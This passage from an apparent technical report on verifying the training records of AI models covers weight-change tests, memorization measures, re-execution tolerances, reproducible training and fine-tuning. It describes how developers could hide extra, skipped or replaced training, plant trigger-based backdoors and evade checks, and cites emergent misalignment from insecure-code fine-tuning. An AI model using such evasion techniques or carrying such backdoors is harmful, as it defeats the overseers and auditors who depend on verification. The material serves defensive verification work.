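| Share skipped | Skipped texts below the value | Trained texts below the value | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 50 | 48 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 950 | 3 | 0.95 |

λ is slightly too high when the developer skipped little, because a few trained texts also fall below the value. If the verifier knows the result for an honest segment of the same model, λ₀, it can correct for this:

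κ ≈ (λ − λ₀) / (1 − λ₀)

For the second row, that gives (0.0975 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.05, the true share.

The derivation assumes that the developer skipped texts at random and that skipping does not shift the value below which 10% of the held-out texts fall. If the missing texts were all safety examples, for instance, they might not behave like average held-out text, so the verifier should compute λ separately for safety examples and compare them with held-out safety examples. If the second assumption is wrong, λ is still an upper limit because the affected term cannot be negative.

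λ can come out slightly below the true share. This happens when the fraction of skipped texts in a sample that fall below the value is less than p and almost no trained texts fall below the value. Choi and colleagues saw this in their results, so a verifier should treat λ as an estimate with sampling error, not as a guaranteed limit.

### How well λ worked

Choi and colleagues simulated skipping 0%, 5%, 50% and 95% of the data in the GPT-2 run. They computed λ from 1% of the data, with 20 random seeds. The value of λ stayed close to zero for segments with no skipped data and consistently separated them from the others, even when only 5% was skipped. When half the data was skipped, the ΔM values formed two groups, one for texts the model had trained on and one for texts it had not.

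The invented example shows why a 1% sample can be enough. Such a sample from a GPT-2 segment has about 4,800 sequences. About 24 of them would fall below the value in an honest segment, and about 47 would if the developer had skipped 5%. These counts vary by chance by about 5 and 7, so the verifier can usually tell the two cases apart. With only 500 sequences, the counts would be about 2 and 5, and the verifier could not tell them apart.

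Choi and colleagues found that λ also gave a tight limit for the Pythia models with 410 million and one billion weights, but not for the one with 70 million. This is probably because the smallest model memorizes its training data only weakly. If 8% of the texts it trained on fall below the 10% value, λ is 0.8 even when nothing is missing. That produces false alarms, and the verifier can rule out very little.

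In the one-billion-weight model, λ increased with the distance between checkpoints but was only about 0.05 for honest data when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. Wide spacing therefore hinders the search for skipped training less than it hinders the search for additions, at least in a model of that size.

A low λ is more informative than a high one. If λ is 0.05, the developer probably skipped no more than about 5% of the segment, but a λ of 0.5 might reflect either skipped data or weak memorization, so the verifier should re-execute segments with a high λ. Choi and colleagues expect re-execution to expose skipped training because it exposed the 50% addition, which is indirect evidence.

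### When additions and omissions occur together

If a developer replaces some declared text with the same amount of undeclared text, the number of steps is correct and the weight-change curve may look normal, but leaving out the declared text still raises λ. In the invented example, replacing a fifth of a segment would raise λ from 0.05 to 0.24. The curve may also spike if the undeclared text is very different from the rest, as with the GitHub data.

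The verifier therefore needs both measurements for every segment. A normal weight change with a high λ suggests replaced data, while a large weight change with a low λ suggests added data. But λ shows only that declared text is missing, not what the developer used instead. Choi and colleagues also warn that combinations of faults they did not test might defeat checks that catch each fault separately.

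### The smallest addition a verifier can find

A score of 5 requires a weight change about 15% longer than normal when the neighbours have a scatter of 3%, and 5% longer when the scatter is 1%. If updates are uncorrelated, those lengths correspond to about 32% and 10% more steps. In the earlier example of 10 trillion tokens, 10% of a segment is 10 billion tokens with 100 checkpoints and one billion with 1,000. A very smooth curve, like the small Pythia model's, or text that pulls the weights in a consistent direction could lower these figures.

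Single documents are far below this limit. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot detect small additions, so it cannot show that a developer trained on a particular copyrighted book or planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave).

Small additions of training data can still change a model's behavior substantially. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models to refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger. When a tenth of the samples in a batch of 16,384 tokens carried the trigger, one Llama model with a billion weights refused 56% of such requests on average, compared with 0.2% after clean training, though the result varied widely between runs. A batch of that size is 0.003% of a GPT-2 segment. Later pre-training might overwrite a backdoor planted early in a run, but one planted in the final steps would remain.

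Small direct edits to the weights are equally hard to find. Suppose an honest weight change has length 5 and someone adds an edit of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The total length is √25.25 ≈ 5.02, an increase of 0.5%. Choi and colleagues list such edits among the faults they cannot detect, and note that these edits too could carry a backdoor.

All these limits also assume the declared settings are true. Training a segment at a lower learning rate than declared changes the weights less, which could offset the effect of extra steps. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a developer could do this without making the model worse.

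## Re-running selected segments

A developer who lowered the learning rate to hide extra steps might leave a normal weight-change curve, but the resulting weights would still differ from those the declared training produces. The verifier can detect this by repeating the declared training. Re-running tests the data, its order and the settings together, without any theory of how far the weights should move. It also takes by far the most compute of any test, and on ordinary hardware the results never match exactly. The verifier therefore has to decide which segments justify the compute and how close a match to require.

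### Measuring the reproduction error

To re-execute segment i, the verifier:

1. loads the checkpoint W_(i−1) with its optimizer state and checks both against the developer's commitment;
2. trains on the declared batches, in the declared order, with the declared code and settings;
3. stops at the step where the developer saved the next checkpoint, and keeps the resulting weights Ŵ_i;
4. measures how far Ŵ_i is from the reported checkpoint W_i.

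Choi and colleagues divide that distance by the average distance the two versions moved:

e = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [ (‖Ŵ_i − W_(i−1)‖ + ‖W_i − W_(i−1)‖) / 2 ]

For example, suppose a model with two weights starts a segment at (1.00, 2.00). The developer reports that it ended at (1.30, 2.40), and the verifier's repeat ends at (1.31, 2.38). The weights moved 0.500 in the reported run and 0.490 in the repeat, and the two endpoints are 0.022 apart. The reproduction error is this gap divided by the mean of the two movements, 0.022 / 0.495, or about 0.05. If the repeat had ended at (1.40, 2.10) instead, the error would be 0.69.

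The error in Choi and colleagues' formula ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2. *SciCheck* instead divides by the distance the repeated version moved, so a segment with no training at all scores 1 rather than 2. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only for the formula it was set for.

The scaling formulas given earlier also predict the error each kind of false record should produce. The figures below assume that updates are uncorrelated, hardware noise is negligible, and undeclared batches do not change the effect of declared ones.

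| What the developer really did | Effect on the weight change | Reproduction error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more steps than declared | 2.5% longer | 0.22 |
| 50% more steps | 22% longer | 0.64 |
| 20% more steps at a lower learning rate | none | 0.42 |
| Replaced 10% of the declared steps | none | 0.45 |
| Skipped half the steps | 29% shorter | 0.83 |
| Used entirely different data | none | 1.41 |
| Did no training | 100% shorter | 2.00 |

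Re-execution is much more sensitive than the weight-change curve because the curve compares only lengths. Undeclared movement at right angles to the declared movement barely changes the segment's length, but its full size appears in the distance between the re-run's final weights and the reported checkpoint. For 5% more steps, that distance is √0.05, or 22% of the segment's length. If all updates pointed the same way, it would be only about 5%, so the advantage depends on updates having mostly unrelated directions, as they did in the Pythia measurements.

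This fits the added-data experiments by Choi and colleagues, in which re-execution separated altered segments from honest ones even when the addition was 1/32 of a segment. They compared the errors with the distances between several honest repeats of the same segment.

### Where the noise comes from

Honest repeats differ mainly because machines add numbers in different orders, but Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes that they had to remove from Open-1B. Some processors compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Apple's graphics processors treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different platforms also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

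Donaghy and colleagues point out that ordinary data-loading software groups the same documents into different batches when the number of machines changes. A verifier with a smaller cluster than the developer's therefore needs the list of items in each batch, because the seed alone may not reproduce those batches.

The way the developer divided the model over its processors also affects whether a re-run matches the original. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-weight model on four processors instead of two, with everything else the same, and some of its predictions changed even before any training. With weights in a 4-bit format, 18 times as many predictions changed as with the usual 16-bit format. Repeating the run on the same two processors gave identical results.

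*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found bit-identical results when running a finished model with four things fixed: the chip model, the software versions, the number format with its matching low-level code, and the number of processors sharing each matrix. Training also involves gradients and communication between machines, so a verifier re-running a training segment would need to fix at least these four things.

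The repeats of ResNet-20 by Jia and colleagues, on a collection of small pictures called CIFAR-10, show how the noise builds up with the number of steps:

| What they repeated | Error relative to two independent models |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| The whole run with deterministic operations | 0.569 |

Deterministic operations are a software setting that removes some of the randomness. They slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and did not reduce the error at all for the larger ResNet-50. For ResNet-20, saving a checkpoint every 390 steps gave a smaller error than deterministic operations did, without the slowdown or the loss of accuracy.

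These reproduction errors look small because they are divided by the distance between two independent models, which is large. In the earlier example, that distance was 141, and a late segment moved the weights by 5. An error of 0.001 on Jia and colleagues' scale would be a distance of 0.14, or about 3% of that segment's movement.

### Why one fixed tolerance does not work

The verifier may not be able to measure the noise once and use a single tolerance for the whole run, because the noise may vary between segments. In the experiment described earlier, where Liu and colleagues changed a small language model's weights by a relative 10⁻⁵, they also compared the next updates of the two copies after 200 steps. The updates differed by 0.960 of an update's length when the copies started from step 2,000, but by only 0.039 when they started from step 4,000.

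At step 2,000, the sensitive checkpoint, a tiny disturbance had about two thirds the effect of training on the batches in a different order, which produced a difference of about 1.43. At step 4,000, the stable checkpoint, the disturbance had less than a thirtieth of that effect. A tolerance loose enough to accept honest training from step 2,000 could also accept a good deal of undeclared training from step 4,000, while one strict enough to catch that undeclared training would reject honest training from step 2,000.

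The comparison is indirect because these are differences between single updates, while the reproduction error is measured over whole segments. A relative change of 10⁻⁵ is also over a hundred times larger than one rounding error in a 4-byte number. But real hardware adds new rounding errors at every step, and when Liu and colleagues made the initial change to the weights ten times smaller, the final separation was about the same.

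The contrast appeared in all three training runs tested, with the sensitive checkpoint between 11 and 46 times as responsive as the stable one. The sensitive checkpoint's position ranged from step 1,500 in one run to step 3,500 in another, so a verifier cannot assume it falls at a fixed step. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.984 with the final separation, so a verifier should expect the most noise where the learning rate is high.

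The problem may be milder in large models late in training. When Liu and colleagues continued training a finished OLMo model with about 1.5 billion weights, similar disturbances changed about 2.3% of its top predictions after 1,000 steps. The figure was 27% when training continued from the small model's sensitive checkpoint.

The file format can also disturb the weights. Storing them in bfloat16 changes a tensor by about 0.15% of its norm, which is 150 times the change that Liu and colleagues made. Jia and colleagues report that 2-byte files added minimal error in their image classifiers, but those files used float16, which is more precise. Starting from the 4-byte copy of the weights avoids this problem too.

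### Setting a tolerance for each segment

The verifier can measure the noise in a segment by re-running it several times. It then checks whether the reported checkpoint is about as far from the repeated results as those results are from one another. Choi and colleagues recommend such repeats before treating a failed segment as proof of a false record.

Suppose a segment moves the weights by 5 and three repeats end about 0.2 apart. A checkpoint produced by the claimed training should also be about 0.2 from each of them. If the developer ran 5% more steps than claimed, the checkpoint would be about 1.1 away, which is easy to detect. But if the repeats end 2 apart, the verifier couldn't distinguish the extra steps from noise. The verifier would then need a shorter segment, so that noise has fewer steps to accumulate.

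This method fails if the verifier's machines are too consistent. With deterministic software, every repeat ends at the same weights, so the measured noise is zero and even a genuine checkpoint from the developer's machines looks wrong. The verifier can get a more realistic spread by repeating the segment on different chips, or with the model split differently across them.

Jia and colleagues suggest a tolerance anywhere between the largest honest error and the distance between two independent models. That upper limit makes sense in an ownership dispute, where the alternative is that the two parties' models are unrelated, but it is far too loose for finding undisclosed training. In the example above, that limit would allow a distance of up to 141, while training for 50% more steps would move the checkpoint by only 3.5.

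One suggestion is that the law could prescribe acceptable tolerances. Because sensitivity varies so much within one run, a regulator would do better to prescribe how to measure the noise and leave the tolerance to be set in each case.

### Training that repeats exactly

The verifier would not need the tolerance if it could reproduce the developer's numbers bit for bit. It could hash the checkpoint from its re-run and compare the hash with the published one. A single undeclared document in the re-run segment, or a tiny edit to the weights, would change the hash. The other methods described so far cannot detect changes nearly that small.

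Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine. A reproducible one also gives the same result on different machines, which an outside verifier usually needs.

Deterministic training is becoming common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic code for the whole of training, with what the company calls "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek gives debugging and stability as its reasons, so developers may adopt determinism without pressure from regulators. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% overhead for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a widely used training library, but that mode does not give the same results on another manufacturer's chips.

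Open-1B achieves reproducibility by fixing the order of every sum, which makes training take 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training, according to Rhyner and colleagues. Their own system, CertiSum, uses a method that needs less computation and works for 4-bit numbers. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition, but some sums need no rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 4 and 4 correctly in any order, because no intermediate total needs a fourth digit. The products of 4-bit numbers are so short that a standard 4-byte total could hold 99.2% of the sums in their test exactly. CertiSum identifies most of these with a quick check and computes the remaining sums by a slower exact method.

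Training an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps with this method produced the same weights and optimizer state, bit for bit, on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, the method made each step 12% to 61% slower than ordinary 4-bit training when inputs were larger, and 15% to 77% slower when they were smaller. Nobody has yet shown an exact match over a full training run, of which 200 steps is a tiny part.

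Making outputs repeatable also slows finished models less than it used to. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes code that gave identical outputs 1,000 times in a row but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version that cut the overhead to about 34%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of sums slows matrix multiplication by about 20%.

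A developer has to choose exactly reproducible training before the run starts. The verifier still needs a tolerance for models that already exist and for those whose developers decline the overhead. Exact reproducibility also doesn't reduce the number of segments to check. Open-1B's many independent auditors might together cover every step, but a verifier working alone has to choose which segments to re-run.

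### Which segments to re-run

Jia and colleagues give two reasons for starting with the largest weight changes. Updates in honest training tend to be small, since overly large ones make training overshoot, and a forger's approximations are easier to detect where the weights changed a lot.

In tests on records made by joining two unrelated runs, re-running only the largest update in each pass was enough to find the jump between the runs, because it was about as large as the distance between two independent models. Re-running one randomly chosen update per pass would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

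The largest weight changes are a poor guide to other faults. Skipped training makes a weight change smaller, and if every segment contains additions, no change is unusually large. In an honest language-model run, the largest changes come near the peak of the learning rate, so a verifier who always re-ran the segments with the largest changes would keep checking the same stage of training. Ranking segments by the outlier score, which corrects for the learning rate, avoids this. Segments that fail the memorization test or have a high λ are also worth re-running.

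With any fixed rule, the developer also knows in advance where the verifier will look. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding random segments, checking more of the large updates and periodically testing the model's performance. Including the final segment every time is also sensible, because no later training can overwrite its effects.

Random selection works only if the developer cannot predict it. *SciCheck* proposes choosing the segments with a number that does not exist until the developer has committed to its checkpoints, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Revealing the choices during training is risky if the number of selected segments is fixed, because a developer who has seen them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. *SciCheck* suggests selecting each segment independently, so that the developer cannot use past choices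 to predict future ones.

### How many random segments are enough

The formula given earlier for undisclosed training applies to false segments of any kind. If a share q of the segments is false and the verifier draws r segments at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most

(1 − q)^r

The exact chance of drawing only honest segments is slightly lower, because each honest segment drawn leaves fewer honest ones behind. To find a false record with 95% probability when 10% of its segments are false, the verifier needs 0.9^r ≤ 0.05, where r is the number of segments drawn. Taking logarithms gives r ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4, so 29 draws are enough.

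| False segments | Draws for 95% detection | Share of a 1,000-segment run | Share of a 144-segment run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 14 | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9% | 20% |
| 5% | 59 | 5.9% | 41% |

As long as a fault covers the same share of the run, the number of segments to re-run at random hardly depends on how many segments there are, so random checks take much less compute when the segments are shorter.

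Random draws are an inefficient way to find a single false segment. If one of 144 segments is false, re-running ten chosen at random has a 10/144 chance of finding it, or about 7%. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to re-run 137 segments.

The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier re-runs it. If it fails with probability d, the chance of missing the fault is at most (1 − q·d)^r. If the tolerance is so loose that half of the false segments pass, the verifier needs 59 draws instead of 29.

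More draws also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each honest segment has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance, an honest record has a 25% chance of at least one failure in 29 draws. After a single failure, the verifier should therefore repeat that segment before rejecting the record.

### How re-execution performed in SciCheck

*SciCheck* reports the largest recent test of random re-execution, although none of the models tested was a language model. The test covered 2,700 training runs of three types of small neural network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights each. The simulated developer was honest in some runs, but in others it tampered with the gradients, trained on corrupted data or invented part of the record. The verifier re-ran ten 50-step segments from each run and also examined statistics that the developer had reported for every step.

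The verifier's F1 scores were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 for the three types of network, and it rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. The F1 score combines the share of rejected runs that were false with the share of false runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that rejected every run in this experiment would score 0.40.

Those averages combine very different results for different faults. The verifier rejected every run with altered gradients or corrupted data, because these faults affected every segment. It accepted 31% to 47% of runs when 10% of the record was invented, 2% to 4% when 30% was invented, and none when 50% was invented. For ten draws, the formula predicts acceptance rates of at most 35%, 3% and 0.1%, so most of the wrongly accepted runs passed because too few segments were drawn.

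Among 45 runs of an image classifier with 10% of the record invented, 22 passed the re-execution test. In 21 of them, none of the ten segments the verifier drew was invented. In the other, the verifier drew a segment in which the developer had computed 35 of the 50 steps and invented the rest. It passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. If updates are uncorrelated, leaving out 15 of 50 steps should produce an error of about √(15/50) ≈ 0.55 in *SciCheck*'s formula, close to the observed 0.58.

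The tolerance was loose because it was ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments. The image classifier's calculations were not exactly repeatable, and its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs. At 0.05, the partly invented segment would have failed by a wide margin.

The reported statistics barely helped to detect invented records. Three detectors compared the reported statistics with those from the verifier's own training run. When given one invented run and one honest run, each detector rated the invented run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A verifier should therefore check a developer's logs rather than accept them as evidence of training.

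The whole method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model once, mostly because the verifier trained its own reference model. This would be infeasible for a large language model. Re-execution took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and is the part that could carry over to larger models. The experiments did not test records designed specifically to pass re-execution.

### Defences since the original scheme

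Security researchers found that a dishonest party can pass the original proof-of-learning check with less computation than honest training requires. Later proposals therefore restrict what the developer can choose, or replace the test that separates honest records from false ones.

Choi and colleagues take the first approach by deriving the starting weights and the data order from the dataset, and add memorization tests that cover every segment. They report that the combination catches all attacks published up to 2023. *SciCheck* adds commitments during training and draws the segments to re-run only after those commitments are made. It also proposes, but has not tested, recomputing the developer's statistics on every re-run segment to expose false ones.

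*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier schemes because their designers chose tests by intuition or observation, and others soon defeated those tests with simple ideas. Chang and colleagues instead model a wide range of attacks mathematically and derive a test from the differences between honest and forged records. To compare training paths, their scheme borrows algorithms from data distillation, a technique for compressing a large dataset into a small one. The scheme resisted the attacks that had defeated earlier ones, but the proof covers only the attacks they modeled. It is meant for ownership disputes, so it does not directly address a developer who did the real training and wants to hide part of it.

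### The combined protocol and its cost

Choi and colleagues combine the cheap tests with re-execution in the order outlined earlier. Their full procedure also specifies what makes a segment suspicious:

1. Check the final model, the seed, the starting weights and the data order.
2. For every segment, take a random 1% of its texts and compute their loss at the checkpoints before and after it. At the later checkpoint, also compute the loss on equally large samples of held-out text and of the whole training set.
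3. Put the segment on the list for re-execution if any of these is true:
   - its texts do not fit the later checkpoint better than random training texts do, even with a larger sample;
   - λ is above the limit the verifier has set for skipped training;
   - the loss on held-out text jumps;
   - the weight change differs clearly from those of neighbouring segments.
4. Add randomly chosen segments, re-execute the whole list, and accept the record if every segment stays within the tolerance.

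Step 2 computes the loss on four samples per segment, each 1% of the segment's size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. Hashing the data adds little to this total.

Re-execution adds the share of the run that the verifier repeats. If the verifier re-runs 39 of 1,000 segments, 29 chosen at random and 10 because they looked suspicious, the total is 1.3% + 3.9% = 5.2% of the original training. If it re-runs 39 of 144 segments, the total is 28%. These totals exclude extra repeats to measure the noise.

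A run the size of Open-1B has about 810 segments of 100 steps. Re-running 29 of them would take about one day on the original 48 processors, compared with almost 28 days for the full training run. The verifier also needs suitable machines. Choi and colleagues note that these may be impossible to obtain if the developer used proprietary or very expensive hardware. The verifier would then have to run the segments on the developer's own cluster or rely on the tests that need less computation.

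## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. Developers then usually train the model further so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests or solves harder problems. These later stages often change the weights much less than pre-training does, but they shape much of the behavior users see. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so the verifier loses one of the main safeguards against a false record.

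### The stages after pre-training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. The method is the same as in pre-training, except that they often compute the loss only on the answers.

*Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions of preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the first model trains to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.

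Reinforcement learning doesn't need human rankings if a program can score the answers, for example by checking the result of a calculation or running tests on code. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out a common form, which usually follows supervised fine-tuning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

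If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first answer has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely.

Developers can run any of these stages with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + B·A in place of W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, while W has 16.8 million. The developer can later add B·A to W. To test a claim that a developer trained a rank-16 adapter and merged it this way, a verifier can subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference for each matrix should have at most 16 independent directions, apart from rounding noise.

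### How far the weights move

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measures the weight changes in thirteen pairs of published models with up to 8 billion weights. It includes the attention and feed-forward matrices but not the embeddings.

| Training between the two models | Weight change as a share of the starting weights' norm |
|---|---|
| From pre-trained model to instruction-following model (seven pairs) | 1.2–12.7% |
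| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% |
| Specialization in code or mathematics, with far more data (three pairs) | 89–156% |

The last row is the closest to pre-training. The other stages moved the weights between 7 and 500 times less than that.

The learning rate and the number of steps account for much of the difference in weight change between stages. In Altaf's experiments on a model with half a billion weights, 1,840 steps of supervised fine-tuning produced a weight change of 10.4. A DPO run then took 570 steps at a quarter of the learning rate. If the updates are uncorrelated, its weight change should be 10.4 × ¼ × √(570/1,840) ≈ 1.4, and Altaf measured 1.37. The scaling formulas for pre-training therefore seem to work for fine-tuning too, at least in small models.

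Reinforcement learning typically uses even lower learning rates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003, 200 times lower than the peak rate in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found average weight changes 10 to 100 times smaller after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*.

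### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. They counted DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Their favoured explanation was that the models trained on text close to what they would have written anyway, which requires little adjustment.

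Later measurements gave different figures, partly because researchers defined "unchanged" differently.

| Measurement | What counts as unchanged | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Differs by at most 0.00001 over the whole stage | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same bfloat16 value after the whole stage | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
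| Miahi and Belilovsky | Same bfloat16 value after one step | about 99% | not measured |

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected to the fixed tolerance because bfloat16 numbers are closer together near zero. A weight of 0.0005 can move two steps on the bfloat16 scale and still count as unchanged.

Rounding explains why so few weights seem to change in a single step. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, so the optimizer was adjusting nearly all of them. But a weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its bfloat16 value changes. At the learning rate they used, that takes about 26 typical steps in the same direction. The 4-byte copy of the weights changes at each of those steps, while the 2-byte bfloat16 copy often stays the same.

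Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone cannot explain the apparent sparsity, because small changes add up in the 4-byte copy and would eventually show. They compared five models trained from the same starting point on different data and found that the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. In their view, the pre-trained model directs visible changes towards particular weights, and rounding hides smaller changes elsewhere. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The two accounts are compatible, since rounding mainly explains single steps and the pre-trained model's influence explains what builds up over a run.

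In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed when they were kept in bfloat16 during training, but at most 0.001% stayed the same when they were kept in a 4-byte format. A count of changed weights is therefore poor evidence of which kind of training took place, unless the verifier knows the number format and learning rate. In the public OLMo 2 files, 52% of the measured weights are identical before and after reinforcement learning, and rounding could account for much of the remaining difference. A verifier needs the 4-byte copy of the weights to measure a stage like this.

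### Small changes, large effects

Two weight changes of the same length can have opposite effects. Altaf added random changes to the weights of the pre-trained Qwen3-0.6B, with the same length as the changes from its real post-training. The model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The instruction-following model that the real post-training produced solved 64.5% with its own prompt format.

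Altaf also trained one model on real preferences and another on the same answer pairs, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. Both weight changes had a length of 1.37 and nearly the same shape. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the second was at chance. A verifier could not have identified which model had learned the preferences, even from a detailed comparison of the weight changes.

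A much larger weight change can also leave performance almost the same. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) randomly set 90% or even 99% of the changes from supervised fine-tuning to zero and scaled up the rest to compensate, and performance stayed comparable. When 90% are removed, the remaining changes are multiplied by 10, which makes the total weight change about √10, or 3.2, times as long as the original.

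Brief fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model did not.

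Such a dataset is far too small for a verifier to detect in pre-training. Altaf's supervised runs used about five million tokens each, counting repeats. In the earlier example of a run on 10 trillion tokens with 100 checkpoints, the detection limit was roughly 10 billion tokens per segment, about 2,000 times as many. A verifier therefore cannot dismiss a late segment just because its weight change is small.

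### Why the dataset-derived seed does not fit

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use data that exists before training, so the developer can derive a seed from it, as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers during training, so each batch depends on the weights at that moment.

Deriving a new seed for each batch of answers would determine their order but would not restore the original guarantee, because the developer has the weights before the answers exist.

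The prompts usually exist before training, so a developer could still commit to them and derive their order from a seed. It could also use the prompts and the hash of the current checkpoint to generate the random numbers for sampling answers. This would leave the developer less freedom to select convenient answers, but the proposal is untested and would work only if the verifier could repeat the sampling.

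### What the record needs instead

For reinforcement learning, the developer has to log the data as the model generates it. Besides the usual checkpoints, optimizer state and settings, the verifier needs:

- the prompts, and every answer in tokens, including those the developer filtered out;
- the probability the model gave each token when it wrote the answer;
- the reward for each answer, with the scoring program or reward model that produced it;
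- the version of the weights that wrote each answer;
- the random seeds, sampling settings and version of the sampling software.

The logs can be smaller than a single checkpoint. A run of 1,000 steps, with 512 answers per step and 4,000 tokens per answer, would produce about 16 GB of logs if each token and its probability together take 8 bytes. A full checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight model takes 112 GB at 14 bytes per weight.

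The version of the weights matters because the trainer and the sampler often run on separate machines. Miahi and Belilovsky report that specialized sampling software can generate answers up to 12 times faster than training software. In one distributed run they cite, sending the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model to the samplers took an average of 14 minutes. The trainer may take several steps during that time, while the samplers still generate answers with older weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes systems that run sampling and training asynchronously. Unless the developer logs the versions, a verifier cannot reconstruct which weights produced which answers.

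### Re-running a reinforcement-learning segment

If the verifier starts from the prompts and generates new answers, even an honestly reported segment may fail, because the verifier may soon be training on different data. If rounding differences changed one token in every 100,000, a step with two million tokens would have about 20 changed tokens, and each could change the rest of its answer. A changed answer may earn a different reward, which also affects the advantages of the other answers in its group. If the second of the four answers in the earlier example became correct, the first answer's advantage would fall from 1.73 to 1.00.

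Splitting the work into three checks avoids this problem:

1. The verifier loads the version of the weights that supposedly wrote an answer and recomputes the probability of each token. If a different model wrote the answer, many tokens will probably have unexpected probabilities.
2. The verifier runs the scoring program again and compares the rewards. If a reward depended on a website or another company's model, the developer has to save the response, because the verifier may not get the same one later.
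3. The verifier trains on the logged answers and rewards, then measures the reproduction error as in pre-training.

The first check needs its own tolerance, because the sampling and training software may compute slightly different probabilities. It also needs more checkpoints than a developer would normally keep. Software that Miahi and Belilovsky built to reduce network traffic could make these checkpoints smaller. It sends only the bfloat16 values that changed, which reduces an update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and the receiver reconstructs the 2-byte weights exactly. Saving 400 such updates would take 56 GB, as much as four full copies of the 2-byte weights. For the third check, the developer would still have to save the optimizer's state and 4-byte weights, but less often.

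The memorization test would also need to change, because reinforcement learning lowers the probability of poorly scored answers. A verifier could instead check whether training made answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

### When the line of checkpoints branches

A developer can also produce a new model without training by combining existing ones. The simplest merge averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Another method adds the weight changes from fine-tuning one model to a different model. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) describes adding the weight difference between the fine-tuned and pre-trained versions of Llama 3 to the pre-trained Llama 3.1.

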